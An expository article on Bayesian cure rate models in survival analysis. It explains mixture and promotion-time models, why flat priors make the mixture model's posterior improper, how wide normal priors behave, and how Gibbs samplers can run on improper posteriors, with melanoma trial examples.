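# Bayesian cure rate models and priors on the share that never has the event

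## What does a Bayesian cure model estimate?

Survival analysis studies waiting times, such as the time from surgery to the return of a tumour. Its standard methods assume that everyone would eventually have the event if followed for long enough. Cure rate models drop that assumption and divide a population into the susceptible, who will have the event at some point, and the cured, who never will. A Bayesian cure model estimates the cured share, written π, and the latency distribution, which is the distribution of waiting times among the susceptible. It starts with a probability distribution over both and updates it using data.

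In a cure model, "cured" means that the event never happens. The term comes from medicine, but Amico and Van Keilegom (2017) note in *Cure models in survival analysis* that economists use the same models for unemployed people who never find another job, and engineers use them for devices that never fail. The word has a loose meaning even in medicine. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets*, an analysis of metastatic melanoma, includes a warning that "cure" refers to a type of statistical model, and that a "cured" patient in that analysis is one who responded to treatment and survived for a long time.

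### Censoring and the plateau

The survival function S(t) is the probability that the waiting time T is longer than t. It starts at 1 and falls as events happen. It falls to zero if everybody is susceptible, but if a share π is cured, it levels off at π because T is infinite for those people.

Follow-up is always limited, though. If a patient joined a trial two years before the analysis and has not relapsed, we know only that T is longer than two years. Statisticians call such a case right-censored. Every cured person in a study is censored, and so are some susceptible people whose event has not happened yet. The two groups' records look the same. Amico and Van Keilegom illustrate this with 300 simulated cases from a model in which 40% are censored: the 32% who are cured, and another 8% who are susceptible but whose observation stopped too early. We can tell these groups apart only because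 the data are simulated.

Statisticians usually plot censored data as a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates S(t) without assuming a formula for it. The curve starts at 1. Each event multiplies its height by the fraction of patients still under observation who did not have the event at that time, so one relapse among ten remaining patients lowers the curve by a tenth of its current height. Censored patients leave the count of those at risk without moving the curve. If many patients are still under observation late in the study and none of them has the event, the curve flattens into a plateau, whose height is the simplest estimate of the cured share. *Cure rate estimation with insufficient follow-up* defines that estimate as the height of the curve at the largest observed time.

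Melanoma trials are the standard example. Ibrahim, Chen and Chu (2012), in *Bayesian methods in clinical trials*, reanalysed E1684, a trial that enrolled 286 high-risk patients between 1984 and 1990 and compared high-dose interferon after surgery with observation alone. The outcome was relapse-free survival, the time until the tumour progressed or the patient died. With almost seven years of follow-up, the survival curves flattened after about five years. The estimated cured share was 0.35 with interferon (95% interval 0.28 to 0.43) and 0.17 without it (0.06 to 0.33). The interval for the untreated patients is wide for a trial of that size. A second trial of the same treatment, E1690, with 427 patients on the two matching arms, gave estimates of 0.44 and 0.32.

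When the event is death, everyone eventually has it. For overall survival in E1690, the estimated cured share in the observation arm was 0.49, which makes sense only as the share of patients whose risk of death became negligible over the years of the trial. The metastatic melanoma analysis deals with this problem by giving the cured group a survival curve based on background mortality, instead of the constant used in the simple model.

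A plateau is also weaker evidence of cure than it looks. Maller, Resnick and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis*, replot the data from the first cure model, which J. W. Boag fitted in 1949 to data on 121 women with breast cancer. The curve looks flat at 0.30 from about 90 months onward, except that one woman died at 120.6 months. They stress that a curve ending above zero suggests some patients are cured but does not prove it, since this can happen by chance when everybody is susceptible.

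### The mixture cure model

Boag's idea was that some patients were permanently cured and that the survival times of the rest followed a lognormal distribution. Berkson and Gage used an exponential distribution in 1952, and the general form now goes by the name of the mixture cure model:

S(t) = π + (1 − π)S_u(t)

Here S_u(t) is the survival function for susceptible people, and F_u(t) = 1 − S_u(t) is the probability that a susceptible person has had the event by time t. The formula adds up the two groups. A cured person is certain to be event-free at t, and a susceptible person is event-free with probability S_u(t).

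To fit the model, one needs the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed data for given values of the unknowns, seen as a function of those unknowns. Each patient supplies one factor. Someone who had the event at time t must have been susceptible, so the factor is

(1 − π)f_u(t)

where f_u is the density of the latency distribution. Someone censored at t was either cured or susceptible and still waiting, so the factor is the sum of the two possibilities:

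π + (1 − π)S_u(t)

*Bayesian Analysis and Applications of a Model for Survival Data* (Tong, 2002) summarises the E1684 survival data, in which 174 patients had died and 110 were censored. The likelihood is therefore a product of 174 factors for the deaths and 110 for the censored patients.

The likelihood has no factor for a person known to be cured, so the model has to estimate the cured share π indirectly. Suppose the survival curve has dropped to 0.40 by the end of the study. The cured share could be 0.25, with a fifth of the susceptible patients still to have the event (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.40). It could also be 0.10, with a third of the susceptible still to have it, or zero, with 40% of all patients still to have it. The patients who had the event don't settle the matter by themselves, because a smaller susceptible share 1 − π and a larger event density f_u among the susceptible can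 give the same product. The model distinguishes these possibilities using the shape of the curve before the study ended and an assumption about how latency distributions behave afterwards. If the assumed distribution has a thin tail, such as the exponential, a flat stretch of the curve suggests that some patients are cured. If it allows very long waits, a flat stretch is weaker evidence of cure, and short follow-up makes this problem much worse.

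Once π and S_u are fixed, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that a particular censored patient is cured:

π / [π + (1 − π)S_u(t)]

If the cured share π is 0.3, a patient who is still event-free when half of the susceptible patients have relapsed has a 0.46 probability of being cured. When 95% of them have relapsed, the probability is 0.90. It reaches 1 only if S_u, the share of susceptible patients who are still event-free, reaches zero. *bayesCureRateModel* (Papastamoulis and Milienos, 2024) describes a program that works with this uncertainty directly. At each step of the computation, it draws the parameters and a yes-or-no cure indicator for every censored case.

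### The promotion-time cure model

The second main model came out of cancer biology in the 1990s, in work by Yakovlev, Tsodikov and colleagues. Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha gave it a Bayesian form in 1999. In this model, N tumour cells remain in a patient after treatment, and each takes its own random time to grow into a detectable tumour. The patient relapses when the first tumour becomes detectable, and never relapses if N is zero.

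Now let N follow a Poisson distribution with mean θ, so that P(N = n) = exp(−θ)θⁿ/n!. Let the growth times be independent of each other and of N, with common distribution function F(t). A patient with n cells is still free of relapse at t if all n cells are still growing, which has probability (1 − F(t))ⁿ. Averaging over the possible values of n gives

S(t) = Σ exp(−θ) θⁿ/n! × (1 − F(t))ⁿ

The sum is the power series of an exponential, so that

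S(t) = exp(−θ) × exp(θ(1 − F(t))) = exp(−θF(t))

As t grows, F(t) approaches 1 and S(t) approaches exp(−θ), which is both the cured share and the probability that N = 0. The growth time of a single cell is called its promotion time.

Nothing in the formula requires cells. N is never observed, and any hidden causes would do. More than that, every promotion-time model with a positive θ can be rewritten as a mixture model by setting

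π = exp(−θ) and S_u(t) = [exp(−θF(t)) − exp(−θ)] / [1 − exp(−θ)]

The conversion also runs backwards. Any mixture model with π strictly between 0 and 1 is a promotion-time model with

θ = −log π and F(t) = log[π + (1 − π)S_u(t)] / log π

F and F_u are different distributions and are easy to confuse. If the cured share is 0.25, θ is about 1.39. When F(t) = 0.5, population survival is exp(−0.69) = 0.5 and S_u is one third. By then a single cell has an even chance of having produced a tumour, but two thirds of the susceptible patients have relapsed, because many of them carry several cells and relapse as soon as the first one produces a tumour.

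| | Mixture model | Promotion-time model |
|---|---|---|
| Survival function | π + (1 − π)S_u(t) | exp(−θF(t)) |
| Cured share | π | exp(−θ) |
| Factor for an event at t | (1 − π)f_u(t) | θf(t) exp(−θF(t)) |
| Factor for a case censored at t | π + (1 − π)S_u(t) | exp(−θF(t)) |

In the promotion-time column, f is the density of F. The promotion-time model's two likelihood factors are the density and survival function of the whole population, as in the mixture model.

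The mixture and promotion-time models can produce the same survival curve for a single group of patients, so data from one group cannot favour one model's explanation over the other's. In *Cure rate models*, Yin and Ibrahim (2005) put both models in one family, indexed by a number from 0 (promotion-time) to 1 (mixture). They remark that most real datasets contain too little information to strongly favour any particular value of the index.

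### Covariates

The models come apart once patients differ in age, treatment and so on. In the mixture model the usual choice is a logistic regression for the probability of being susceptible:

1 − π(x) = exp(x′β) / [1 + exp(x′β)]

Here x lists the patient's characteristics, called covariates, and β lists the coefficients to estimate. This logistic link keeps π between 0 and 1 whatever the coefficients are. The latency distribution can have its own covariates and coefficients, as in Kızılaslan and Vitelli's *Bayesian Semiparametric Mixture Cure (Frailty) Models* (2025). The model then allows for a treatment that raises the cured share but doesn't help the people it fails to cure.

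In the promotion-time model θ must be positive, so it usually gets a log link, θ(x) = exp(x′β), which makes the cured share exp(−exp(x′β)). A covariate that acts through θ affects both the cured share and the timing of events among the uncured. A lower θ means more cured people and fewer hidden causes among the rest, so their events come later. *Bayesian Causal Machine Learning for Cure Models* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because information about the cured share helps to estimate the latency distribution and vice versa. That is an advantage when the link between the two is real. If a drug cures some patients and hastens relapse in the others, a promotion-time model whose F is the same for everybody will get at least one of these effects wrong.

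The hazard is the rate at which events happen among people who have not had one yet. In the promotion-time model it equals θ(x)f(t), so covariates multiply it by the same factor at all times. Medical statisticians like this property, called proportional hazards, because a single ratio then describes a treatment effect. The population hazard in the mixture model generally lacks this property.

### Priors and posteriors

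A cure model can be fitted by maximum likelihood, which picks the values of the unknowns that make the data most probable. A Bayesian analysis adds a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what is known or assumed about the unknowns before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood and rescaling so that the total probability is 1 gives the posterior, the distribution for the unknowns after seeing the data.

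If ten patients are watched for so long that any susceptible one would certainly have relapsed, and three have not, the likelihood for the cured share π is proportional to π³(1 − π)⁷. With a prior that is flat between 0 and 1, the posterior mean of π is 4/12, or about 0.33. With a sceptical prior proportional to (1 − π)⁸, whose mean is 0.1, the posterior mean is 0.2. With only ten patients, the choice of prior still matters. This case is easy because the long follow-up removed all doubt about who was cured. In practice S_u is also unknown and the integrals have no closed form, so analysts approximate the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws a long series of random samples from it.

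Yin and Ibrahim's analysis of E1690 is a typical example. They gave the coefficients normal priors with mean zero and variance 10,000, wide enough to have little influence, and gave equal prior probability to five values of the index that connects the two models. The posterior mean of the coefficient for age was 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.02 to 0.47, which in their model means that older patients had a smaller cured share. The coefficient for interferon was −0.24, which would mean a larger cured share, but its interval, from −0.65 to 0.18, included zero.

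A completely flat prior for the coefficients, with the same density everywhere on the real line, is improper, meaning that its total mass is infinite and it isn't a probability distribution. Statisticians often use improper priors anyway, because the posterior can still be a probability distribution. This happens when the likelihood falls quickly enough in every direction for the product of prior and likelihood to have a finite integral. Otherwise, the integral is infinite and the posterior doesn't exist.

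Yin and Ibrahim state that in the mixture model, a flat prior on the coefficients for the cured share always gives an improper posterior, one that can't be normalized into a probability distribution, and that the promotion-time model avoids this. According to Tong, this was one of the drawbacks that Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha tried to overcome in 1999. Bayesian work has leaned toward the promotion-time model ever since, and Kızılaslan and Vitelli say most Bayesian mixture cure models are recent. The difference between the two models is large in practice, even though they describe exactly the same survival curves for a single group of patients.

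## Why can a flat prior leave a mixture cure model with no posterior?

Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha proved the impropriety result in their 1999 paper, and Tong quotes it in full. It concerns mixture cure models in which a binomial regression links the cured share to the covariates. The regression is usually logistic, but the result holds for any formula that turns x′β into a probability through a continuous distribution function. If the coefficients β have a flat prior, the posterior is always improper, however large the trial and whatever the prior on the latency distribution, which describes the waiting times.

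### Where the integral diverges

A model without covariates is enough to see why. Its regression has one coefficient, the intercept, which is the logit of π with the sign reversed, where

logit π = log[π / (1 − π)]

A flat prior on the intercept is therefore a flat prior on logit π. To express the same prior as a density for π, we multiply by the rate at which logit π changes with π, which gives

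1 / [π(1 − π)]

This density rises so steeply near 0 and 1 that the area under it is infinite at both ends. Each tenfold decrease in π, such as from 0.01 to 0.001, adds about 2.3 to the area, and there are infinitely many such steps before π reaches 0. The posterior can be finite only if the likelihood falls to zero as π does, so that these areas shrink.

The likelihood of a mixture cure model doesn't do that. As π goes to zero, the factor for an event, (1 − π)f_u(t), tends to f_u(t). The factor for a censored patient, π + (1 − π)S_u(t), tends to S_u(t). The whole likelihood tends to

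L₀ = (product of f_u(t) over the events) × (product of S_u(t) over the censored patients)

L₀ is the likelihood of an ordinary survival model in which everybody is susceptible. It may be very small, but it is positive, because a susceptible patient could have gone without the event for as long as any of the censored patients did. Near π = 0, the posterior integral therefore behaves like L₀ times the integral of 1/π, which is infinite for any positive L₀.

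In the earlier example of ten patients whose cure status is known, the flat prior on logit π gives a proper posterior. Multiplying the likelihood, π³(1 − π)⁷, by the prior density, 1/[π(1 − π)], leaves π²(1 − π)⁶, which has a finite integral. Each of the three known cures contributes a factor of π, so the likelihood is zero when π is zero. Ordinary survival data contain no known cures, so their likelihood has no such factors.

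One event is enough to stop the integral from diverging at π = 1, because its factor 1 − π cancels the 1/(1 − π) in the prior. If nobody in the study has had the event yet, every patient contributes π + (1 − π)S_u(t), which tends to 1 as π does, so the integral diverges at π = 1 as well as at π = 0.

So far the latency distribution has been fixed. If its parameters are unknown, L₀ is averaged over their prior, and an average of positive numbers is positive. The choice of prior for the latency distribution therefore does not affect the theorem.

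A flat prior still leaves no posterior when the cure share depends on covariates. The coefficient values that give every patient in the study at least an even chance of being susceptible form a region of infinite volume, because a large enough intercept brings every patient above one half whatever the other coefficients are. Throughout this region, each event contributes a factor of at least f_u(t)/2 to the likelihood, and each censored patient contributes at least S_u(t). With d events, the likelihood is therefore never below the positive constant L₀/2ᵈ in the region, so its integral is infinite.

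The word "always" in the theorem depends on two conditions that hold in nearly every application. The regression must have an intercept, and the latency distribution must have no upper limit. If a regression has no intercept, and its single covariate is 1 for one of only two patients and −1 for the other, the posterior can be proper. When both patients relapse, any coefficient that makes one of them almost certainly susceptible makes the other almost certainly cured, so the likelihood goes to zero in both directions and the flat prior gives a proper posterior. The second condition matters because, if every susceptible patient were certain to relapse within ten years, a patient still free of relapse after twelve would be known to be cured and would contribute a factor of π to the likelihood. The exponential, Weibull and lognormal distributions allow arbitrarily long waits, so they never supply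 that factor.

### Adding an earlier trial

One might try to fix the prior with data from an earlier study. Statisticians often do this with a power prior, which multiplies a starting prior by the likelihood of the earlier data raised to a power a0 between 0 (which ignores the earlier data) and 1 (which counts them in full). Tong, for example, analyses the melanoma trial E1684 under promotion-time models, using historical data from E1673, a trial of 650 patients.

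A second theorem from the 1999 paper shows that when the starting prior is flat, the mixture model's power prior is improper, and so is the posterior after the new trial is added. As the cured share goes to zero, the likelihood of the earlier trial also levels off at a positive constant, which stays positive when raised to the power a0. Multiplying by the likelihood of the new trial brings in another positive constant. Adding more old trials lowers the tail of the integrand but never brings it to zero, so the integral remains infinite. The analyst needs a proper starting prior to make use of the earlier data.

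### Flat on which scale?

A uniform prior on π itself avoids this problem. It integrates to 1, and the likelihood is bounded in π for fixed waiting-time parameters. If the prior on those parameters is also proper, the posterior exists even if no patient has had the event.

The uniform prior on π works where the flat prior on logit π fails because they are very different distributions. On the logit scale, the uniform prior is a bell-shaped curve centred at zero, with tails that fall exponentially. It gives a 2% probability to the cured share being below 1% or above 99%. The flat prior on logit π puts infinite mass below 1%, infinite mass above 99%, and finite mass in between. Someone who chooses it to express ignorance is in effect assuming that the cured share is close to 0 or 1.

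### Vague priors that are proper

Most analysts avoid the theorem by using a normal prior with a large variance, which is proper, so the posterior exists. But a wide normal prior on the logit scale is still nearly flat, so it also puts most of its weight on cured shares near 0 or 1.

A normal prior on logit π with mean zero and standard deviation 100 (variance 10,000) puts about 48% of its mass on a cured share below 1% and another 48% on a cured share above 99%. A cured share of 1% corresponds to a logit π of −4.6, which is only 0.046 standard deviations from the centre. Less than 4% of the mass is left for the values in between, where almost every medical application lies. The program by Papastamoulis and Milienos defaults to a normal prior with variance 100 for each regression coefficient. A prior that wide on logit π would still put 65% of its mass on cured shares below 1% or above 99%.

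Whether this matters depends on the data. Suppose ten patients enter a study, seven relapse, and three are still relapse-free at a time when 5% of susceptible patients would be. For simplicity, assume the latency distribution is known. If nobody were cured, the chance of three or more patients remaining relapse-free would be about 1%. The data point fairly clearly to a cured share π of around 0.3, and a uniform prior on π gives a posterior mean of 0.30. Normal priors on logit π give quite different results.

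| Prior | Prior probability that π is below 1% or above 99% | Posterior probability that π is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on π | 2% | 0.1% |
| Normal on logit π, standard deviation 10 | 65% | 13% |
| Normal on logit π, standard deviation 100 | 96% | 68% |
| Normal on logit π, standard deviation 1,000 | 99.6% | 96% |
| Flat on logit π | Undefined (infinite mass) | No posterior |

The data are the same in every row, but as the normal prior gets wider, the posterior moves toward the conclusion that practically nobody is cured. The flat prior is the limit of this progression. Widening the prior lowers its density around π = 0.3, where the likelihood is high, but leaves nearly half of its mass close to π = 0, where the likelihood is low but positive. Past a certain width, the mass near π = 0 dominates the posterior. An analyst who picked a standard deviation of 1,000 to be safe would therefore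 report a result driven by the prior.

With more patients, the effect disappears for any prior that someone would actually use. If the example is ten times larger, so that 70 of 100 patients relapse and 30 are still waiting, the likelihood near π = 0 is smaller than at its peak by a factor of about 10¹⁴. The prior's standard deviation would have to reach tens of trillions before the region near zero had as much posterior probability as the region around the peak. The posterior under a flat prior still doesn't exist, but the tail that makes the integral infinite matters only at values far beyond the range of a vague normal prior.

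### The E1690 analysis

This probably explains why the best-known applied example looks so well behaved. The E1690 analysis by Yin and Ibrahim averaged over five models, from promotion-time (index 0) to mixture (index 1), and its wide normal priors on the coefficients had to be proper. The theorem covers only the mixture model, but the same argument applies to the three intermediate models too. For an index a above zero, as the intercept in their regression grows, the population survival curve tends to

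(1 − F(t))^(1/a)

This is an ordinary survival curve with no cured patients, and the data have positive likelihood under it. So with a flat prior, four of the five models in the average would have had no posterior.

Yin and Ibrahim checked the results by changing one prior at a time. Raising the standard deviation of the coefficients' priors from 100 to 1,000 moved the interferon coefficient from −0.238 to −0.245, the age coefficient from 0.236 to 0.235, and the intercept from 0.526 to 0.530. Making the prior on the baseline event rate ten times more spread out had equally little effect. They concluded that the model is very robust "for a wide range of noninformative priors".

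The range of priors tested was narrower than it sounds, because every prior for the coefficients was extremely wide. For a man of average age in the observation arm, whose cured share depends only on the intercept, the original prior puts 96% of its probability on cured shares below 1% or above 99% under the mixture model, and 98% under the promotion-time model. The figures are higher still for a woman on interferon, because two more coefficients enter the sum. Going from a standard deviation of 100 to 1,000 replaces one such prior with another. The stability of the estimates shows that the trial carried enough information to overwhelm the tails, but it doesn't show what would have happened with a prior that favoured, say, cured shares below 20%. For comparison, the normal prior in *A Bayesian Hierarchical Mixture Cure Modelling Framework to Utilize Multiple Survival Datasets* is centred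 at −0.1 on the logit scale and gives about a 10% chance to a cured share above 0.6.

The E1690 results above assume that the baseline event rate is constant over time. When Yin and Ibrahim allowed a different rate in each of four periods, the intercept rose from 0.526 to 0.699, which means a smaller cured share. The change is less than one posterior standard deviation, so they could reasonably call the estimates close, but it is more than thirty times the change from widening the coefficients' priors.

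### Is impropriety a fault of the model?

In *Analysis of Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, Liu and Roy agree with Tong that the mixture model's need for a proper prior is a serious drawback. On this view, the model is defective because it prevents a convenient default analysis. Liu and Roy prove that their version of the promotion-time model has a proper posterior under a flat prior if the data meet certain conditions.

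One can also read the theorem as a warning about the data. The integral diverges because censored survival data never completely exclude the possibility that everybody is susceptible, and this is true of the ten patients above under any prior. The flat prior therefore gives no posterior, while the wide normal prior gives one that depends heavily on an arbitrary number. This seems the more useful reading for small or immature studies. For a large trial with a long plateau, the theorem is closer to a technicality, and almost any proper prior will deal with it.

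### Why a sampler may run anyway

An analyst who gives the coefficients a flat prior by mistake may never find out. Software for these models draws samples without computing the posterior integral, so it can keep drawing them even when no posterior exists.

The usual method is Gibbs sampling, which draws each group of unknowns in turn from its distribution given the current values of the others. *A Bayesian Mixture Cure Rate Model for Estimating Short-Term and Long-Term Recidivism* uses a typical scheme, though with proper priors. The sampler first draws a cure indicator for every censored person, using that person's current probability of being cured. It then draws the logistic coefficients, treating the indicators as observed data, and then the parameters of the latency distribution.

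With a flat prior and no covariates, the step that draws the intercept looks harmless. If the indicators currently label k of the n patients as cured, the distribution of π is proportional to

πᵏ⁻¹(1 − π)ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

This distribution is proper as long as at least one patient is labelled cured and at least one is not. The imaginary cures supply the factors of π that the real data lack, so the program can draw from it.

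If the program labels every censored patient susceptible, k is zero, the distribution has infinite mass near π = 0, and the draw is impossible. In the example of ten patients, the chance of this in any one round is about 1 in 900 when π is 0.3, so a run of ordinary length would include such a round. If each of the 110 censored patients in E1684 had the same individual chance of being labeled susceptible as in that example, the chance of all 110 getting the label at once would be about 10⁻¹⁰⁸. That would in practice never happen, so the program would run to the end and print a mean, a standard deviation and a 95% interval for a posterior that doesn't exist.

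In other models even this rare breakdown doesn't occur, because each step of the sampler draws from a proper distribution although the posterior is improper. Hobert and Casella studied this problem in *The Effect of Improper Priors on Gibbs Sampling*, using a model of grouped observations whose group averages vary around an overall mean. Their prior makes the posterior improper, with infinite mass where the variance between groups is close to zero. They simulated seven groups of five observations, ran the sampler for 15,000 rounds to give any problem time to appear, and then recorded the next 1,000. The histograms of the variances between and within groups looked reasonable. Hobert and Casella also cited published analyses, including one in animal breeding, that had reported plausible posterior curves from improper posteriors.

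They proved that as such a chain runs longer, the probability of finding it in any bounded region around its starting point goes to zero. But this holds in the limit, and a finite run may show no sign of it. When Hobert and Casella started the between-group variance at 10⁻⁵⁰, it fell to about 10⁻¹²² after 20,000 rounds, but after a million rounds the chain was back among sensible values. In another example, the posterior had a clear peak separated from the infinite mass by a region of extremely low probability. A chain that started near the peak stayed there, and one that started with the variance at 10⁻³⁰ got stuck at zero.

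The second example is the closest to a cure model with a good plateau. There is a peak at a sensible cured share and, far to one side, an endless flat stretch where π is practically zero. A chain that starts near the peak may stay there for the whole run. Its output is then close to that of a legitimate analysis that cuts the prior off at some tiny value of π. Hobert and Casella make a similar point about their own example, but add that the chain could still fall into the bad region at any time.

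The failure is easier to see if the plateau is weak. A sampler that takes small random steps in logit π, without using cure indicators, will eventually reach the flat stretch. The likelihood there is practically constant, so the chain drifts like a random walk, with logit π passing −20, −50 and −200. The chain does return now and then, but the average length of these excursions is infinite. On a plot of π the drift looks like a line at zero, so the analyst has to plot logit π itself. Starting one chain deep in the flat region, for example at logit π = −50, is an easy test, since that chain will drift while the others stay near the peak.

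Standard convergence checks are less useful than they seem. Hobert and Casella note that these checks assess when a chain will converge and assume that it will. Their own attempts at a diagnostic worked mainly when the chain's problems were already obvious. According to *Sampling difficulties with problematic priors*, a section of the manual for the statistical program Stan, Gibbs sampling can look efficient and well behaved on a model with two intercepts that the data can't separate, even though it isn't exploring the posterior properly. Stan uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which the manual warns behaves differently in practice.

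According to Hobert and Casella, the only foolproof remedies are to use proper priors or to prove beforehand that the posterior is proper. Scientists often do neither. Tak et al. (2017) reviewed 75 articles in two astronomy journals and found 23 that reported Bayesian analyses without rigorously establishing that the posterior was proper. Those posteriors may have been proper, but readers had no assurance that they were.

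Proper priors remove the mathematical failure, but in a cure model they can also remove the warning signs. In the example with ten patients and a normal prior with standard deviation 100, when the program labels all three censored patients susceptible, the next draw of logit π comes from roughly the left half of the prior. Half of those draws are below −67, where π is less than 10⁻²⁹. The next round then labels all three susceptible again, and the chain typically stays near π = 0 for dozens of rounds until a draw lands close to the peak. A plot of the chain shows long spells near zero between spells at sensible values. Given enough rounds, the chain will pass every convergence check, and the 68% probability that fewer than 1% of patients are cured will be a correct calculation from that prior.

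## When does the promotion-time model accept a flat prior?

Chen, Ibrahim and Sinha (1999), in *A new Bayesian model for survival data with a surviving fraction*, proved the mixture model's failure and also showed that the promotion-time model S(t) = exp(−θF(t)), with θ = exp(x′β), can have a proper posterior even if every coefficient in β has a flat prior. The result holds under one condition on the data and others on the priors for F, the distribution of promotion times.

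### The conditions

The original theorem takes F to be a Weibull distribution:

F(t) = 1 − exp(−e^λ t^α)

The parameter λ sets how fast cells grow into detectable tumours, and the shape α sets whether the rate of detection rises or falls with time. The form is still in use. Li, Li and Chen (2024), in *Bayesian Inference of A Unified Estimand under Survival Models with Cure Fraction*, use it to reanalyse the melanoma trial E1684. In the form that Tong works with, the conditions are as follows:

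- The covariate rows of the patients who had the event have full rank.
- The prior on λ is proper.
- The prior on α is proportional to α^(r−1) e^(−sα), where s is positive and r is greater than −d, d being the number of events.

Full rank means that the patients who relapsed differ enough in their covariates to identify every coefficient. With an intercept and a treatment indicator, this requires at least one relapse in each arm of the trial.

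The condition on α is easy to meet. If r is positive, the prior is an ordinary gamma distribution. If r is zero or negative, the prior is improper because it has infinite mass near α = 0, but the theorem still holds as long as there are enough events. With the 174 deaths in E1684, any r above −174 satisfies the condition.

### Why the integral converges

Consider one patient who relapsed at time t, and write u for x′β, so that θ = e^u. This patient's factor in the likelihood is e^u f(t) exp(−F(t)e^u). With a flat prior on u, we need its integral over the whole real line. Substituting v = F(t)e^u turns the integral into

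[f(t)/F(t)] × ∫ e^(−v) dv = f(t)/F(t)

where v runs from 0 to infinity. The answer is finite. For small u the factor e^u shrinks, because a patient with almost no tumour cells is unlikely to relapse. For large u the exponential shrinks, because a patient with a huge number of cells would have relapsed before t. The mixture model has only the first of these brakes, which is why its integral is infinite.

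Suppose there are k coefficients. By the rank condition, we can choose k relapsed patients with linearly independent covariate rows and use their values of u as coordinates in place of β. Every other relapse contributes a factor of at most f(t)/F(t), and every censored patient contributes at most 1. Replacing these factors with their bounds leaves an integral that splits into k separate integrals, each of the form above. Up to a constant factor, the integral over β is therefore at most the product of f(t)/F(t) over all the relapses.

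What remains is to bound that ratio. For the Weibull distribution,

f(t)/F(t) = (α/t) × z/(e^z − 1), where z = e^λ t^α

Since e^z − 1 is at least z, the ratio is at most α/t for every λ. With d events, the whole integral is therefore at most a constant times α^d. Multiplying by the prior on α gives α^(d+r−1) e^(−sα), which has a finite integral exactly when d + r and s are both positive. The bound doesn't depend on λ, and a proper prior on λ integrates to 1, which completes the proof.

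Tong extends the argument to log-logistic and gamma promotion times, where f(t)/F(t) also stays below α/t. Tong's first theorem for the Gompertz distribution, whose hazard is αe^(λt), allows the same improper priors on α, but its proof relies on f(t)/F(t) being at most a constant times α. That bound fails when α is small, because f(t)/F(t) then approaches λ/(1 − e^(−λt)), which doesn't shrink with α. In the Gompertz case α sets the overall speed, as e^λ does in the Weibull case, so α needs the proper prior, which Tong's second Gompertz theorem requires.

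### What goes wrong if λ is flat as well

A bound that diverges doesn't prove that the integral does, but here the divergence is real. Let β₀ be the intercept and let φ = β₀ + λ. Hold φ fixed and send λ to minus infinity. Each cell now grows ever more slowly, while the number of cells rises to compensate. For small e^λ, F(t) is close to e^λ t^α, so θF(t) approaches e^φ t^α and

S(t) → exp(−e^φ t^α)

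This is an ordinary Weibull survival curve with no cured patients. The likelihood along this path depends only on φ and α, and it approaches a positive limit. If β₀ and λ both have flat priors, the posterior density does not fall to zero along this infinitely long path, so the posterior is improper. The mixture model fails in the same way.

The survival curve approaches its no-cure limit quickly as λ falls. Suppose α = 1 and φ = 0. When λ = 0, θ is 1, the cured share is 37%, and 53% of patients are event-free after one year. When λ = −3, θ is 20, the cured share is about two in a billion, and 37.7% of patients are event-free after one year, compared with 36.8% if no one were cured. Lowering λ further shrinks the cured share by a large factor but barely changes the observable curve.

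### "Always proper"

Later papers sometimes omit the conditions. In *Cure rate models*, Yin and Ibrahim write that the promotion-time model's posterior is "always proper" with a uniform prior on the coefficients. But in *A General Class of Bayesian Survival Models*, published the same year (2005), they credit the 1999 paper with a result that holds "under some mild conditions". Tong at one point describes the Weibull posterior as proper even if the prior on λ and α is improper, which can't be right, as the path with slower and slower cells shows.

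The conditions are mild, but a small trial can violate them. Suppose 20 patients get a new drug, 20 do not, and all of the relapses are among the untreated. As the treatment coefficient goes to minus infinity, θ for treated patients goes to zero and their likelihood factors exp(−θF(t)) rise to 1. The likelihood does not fall to zero, so a flat prior on that coefficient gives an improper posterior. An automatic flat prior would therefore fail for the result the investigators would most like to see.

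The rank condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the relapses don't determine some combination of coefficients, the censored patients sometimes can, provided that moving the combination in either direction would make some of them almost certain to have relapsed already. An analyst can check the rank condition in one line of code, so there is little reason to rely on the censored patients instead.

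### Adding earlier data

With a flat starting prior, a power prior built from an earlier trial can be proper for the promotion-time model, but not for the mixture model. Tong, following the 1999 paper, treats the exponent a0 as unknown and gives it a beta prior with density proportional to a0^(p−1)(1 − a0)^(q−1). The joint prior is then proper if the earlier trial's events meet the rank condition, the priors on λ and α are proper, q is positive, and p exceeds the number of coefficients k.

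The last requirement looks odd, but a short calculation explains it. Raising an event's likelihood factor to the power a0 and integrating over u gives, apart from a factor involving f(t),

Γ(a0)/[a0F(t)]^a0

which behaves like 1/a0 when a0 is small. With k coefficients the integral grows like 1/a0^k. In words, as a0 approaches zero the earlier trial counts for less and less, and the infinite mass of the flat starting prior comes back. The prior on a0 has to make such values rare enough to cancel this growth. With an intercept and three covariates, p must be above 4, so a uniform prior on a0 (p = q = 1) isn't allowed. Someone who wanted to discount the earlier trial heavily could still do it, by making q large too.

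### Two equivalent models, two different answers

The promotion-time model accepts a flat prior and the mixture model doesn't, even though each can be rewritten as the other, partly because "flat" refers to different scales. In the mixture model, the usual flat prior is on logit π. In the promotion-time model, θ usually has a log-linear model (Lambert and Bremhorst, 2018), so a flat prior on the intercept is flat on log θ.

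Since π = exp(−θ), we have log θ = ln(−ln π). Multiplying a constant density by the rate at which this changes with π gives the implied prior on the cured share:

1/(π |ln π|)

Under a flat prior on log θ, the density of π behaves like 1/(1 − π) near π = 1, as it does under a flat prior on logit π. Both priors also have infinite area near π = 0, but the area builds up far more slowly with the flat prior on log θ. Going from a cured share of 1% to 0.1% adds 0.41, the next tenfold decrease adds 0.29, and the one after that adds 0.22, while each step adds about 2.3 on the logit scale. To collect as much area below 1% as lies between 1% and 90%, one has to go down to a cured share of about 1 in 90,000 on the logit scale and about 10⁻⁸⁷ on the log θ scale.

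But the area is still infinite, so the change of scale can't be the whole explanation. The impropriety theorem also covers the link π = exp(−exp(x′β)), so a mixture model with this link and a flat prior has an improper posterior too.

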